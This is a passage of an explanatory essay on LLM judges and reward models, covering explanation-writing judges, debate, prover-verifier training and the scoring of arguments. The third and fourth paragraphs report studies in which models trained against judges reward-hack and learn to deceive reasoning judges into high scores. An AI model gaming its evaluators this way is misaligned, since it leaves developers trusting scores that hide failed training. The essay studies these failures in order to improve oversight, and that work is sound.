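A judge that must explain its choice might notice a gap that it would otherwise miss. In *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) had a language model write several explanations of which of two answers was better, and trained it to prefer explanations that led to the human choice over those that did not. The resulting judge agreed with people on 72.4% of creative writing comparisons, compared with 69.4% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same labels. In mathematics and programming, the two were almost equal. The judge that wrote explanations was also less affected by a bias that the researchers had added to the training data.

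However, high agreement with human labels doesn't guarantee that a judge will be useful in training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a strong model, GPT-OSS-120B, score answers, and trained smaller judges to predict those scores. Some judges gave only a score, while others reasoned first. The two kinds agreed with the strong model to a similar degree, but had very different effects when used to train other language models.

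Models trained with score-only judges soon showed ordinary reward hacking. Their scores from the judge kept rising while their scores from the strong model fell. Giving these judges a rubric did not solve the problem. Models trained with reasoning judges earned high scores from the strong model too, and the results improved when the judge reasoned for longer.

But when Liu and colleagues read the high-scoring answers, they found that the models had learned to deceive the judges. The deception even worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much stronger model. Training with reasoning judges had therefore replaced one kind of reward hacking with another that was harder to detect. A developer who checked only the scores would have concluded that the training had worked.

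### Debate and prover-verifier training

A judge might find a hidden flaw more easily if another model were rewarded for pointing it out. In debate, two language models argue for competing answers, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winning model. Proponents hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose. D's opponent, for instance, would only need to ask why a man who drives 80 past a school would obey a speed limit of 30.

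Whether debate favors true answers or eloquent ones depends on the judge. A simple way to see this is to adapt the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(the true side wins) = sigmoid(t + e),

where t is the advantage that the judge gives to the truth, and e is the advantage that the true side gains from being more eloquent. If t is 1 and the debaters are equally eloquent, the true side wins 73% of debates. If the false side is more eloquent by 1, the true side wins only half of them.

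The win rates in Suttle and Lillis's experiment on court cases roughly indicate the sizes involved. On this scale, a summary of the real legal arguments was worth 0.04 to 0.75 when eloquence was equal, while the strongest advocate's advantage over the weakest was 0.5 to 2.2. The comparison isn't exact, since stronger advocates may also have found better legal points, and hard appeals have no certain right answer. Still, it suggests that debaters should be evenly matched, which removes e but doesn't increase t. The easiest way to match them is to have a model debate a copy of itself.

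Prover-verifier training uses problems with known answers. One model, the prover, writes solutions, some of them deliberately wrong but convincing. A smaller model, the verifier, learns to tell the correct solutions from the wrong ones. The prover also learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, which should favor reasoning that a weaker reader can follow. This method suits mathematics better than arguments about speed limits, which have no answer key. Without one, nobody can tell whether the verifier has learned to recognize good reasoning or just a convincing style.

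### Objections to scoring arguments

*A valid argument can have false premises.* An answer could draw valid conclusions from an invented town, and Lean and GAAR would both accept the logic. Reconstruction still helps, because it replaces the vague question of whether an answer is good with specific claims that a person or a model with a search engine can look up. For D, the most important claim to check is whether drivers who ignore one limit obey a lower one, which a city could measure on streets where the limit has already changed.

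*Most everyday arguments are not deductive.* Ryu and colleagues handle such arguments by adding a premise to the effect that if the other premises are true, the conclusion is true. This can be too strict. In the earlier argument from one town's fall in serious injuries, the added premise would be false, but the fall is still some evidence for the conclusion. A judge that rejected every argument whose added premise is false would reject many reasonable ones. Argument graphs handle this better because they allow a premise to be scored 0.4 instead of marked false. But the formula doesn't determine that score, and people may reasonably disagree about it.

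*Wording can also affect the model that extracts the argument.* Freedman and colleagues measured this by having GPT-5 paraphrase arguments without changing their meaning. The untrained scorer's ratings of equivalent arguments typically varied by about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than half of the 0.2 that D's scene added in the worked example. Their most consistent scorer's ratings varied by about 0.07. Adding an anecdote or a frightening scene might change the scores more than these ordinary paraphrases did.

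Developers can test for this with pairs like C and D. The extracting model should produce the same premises from both answers, including the unstated one about drivers obeying the new limit, and the scorer should rate those premises equally. If the model extracts a more plausible premise from D, such as "most drivers would obey a limit of 30", the scene has influenced the reward before any checking begins.
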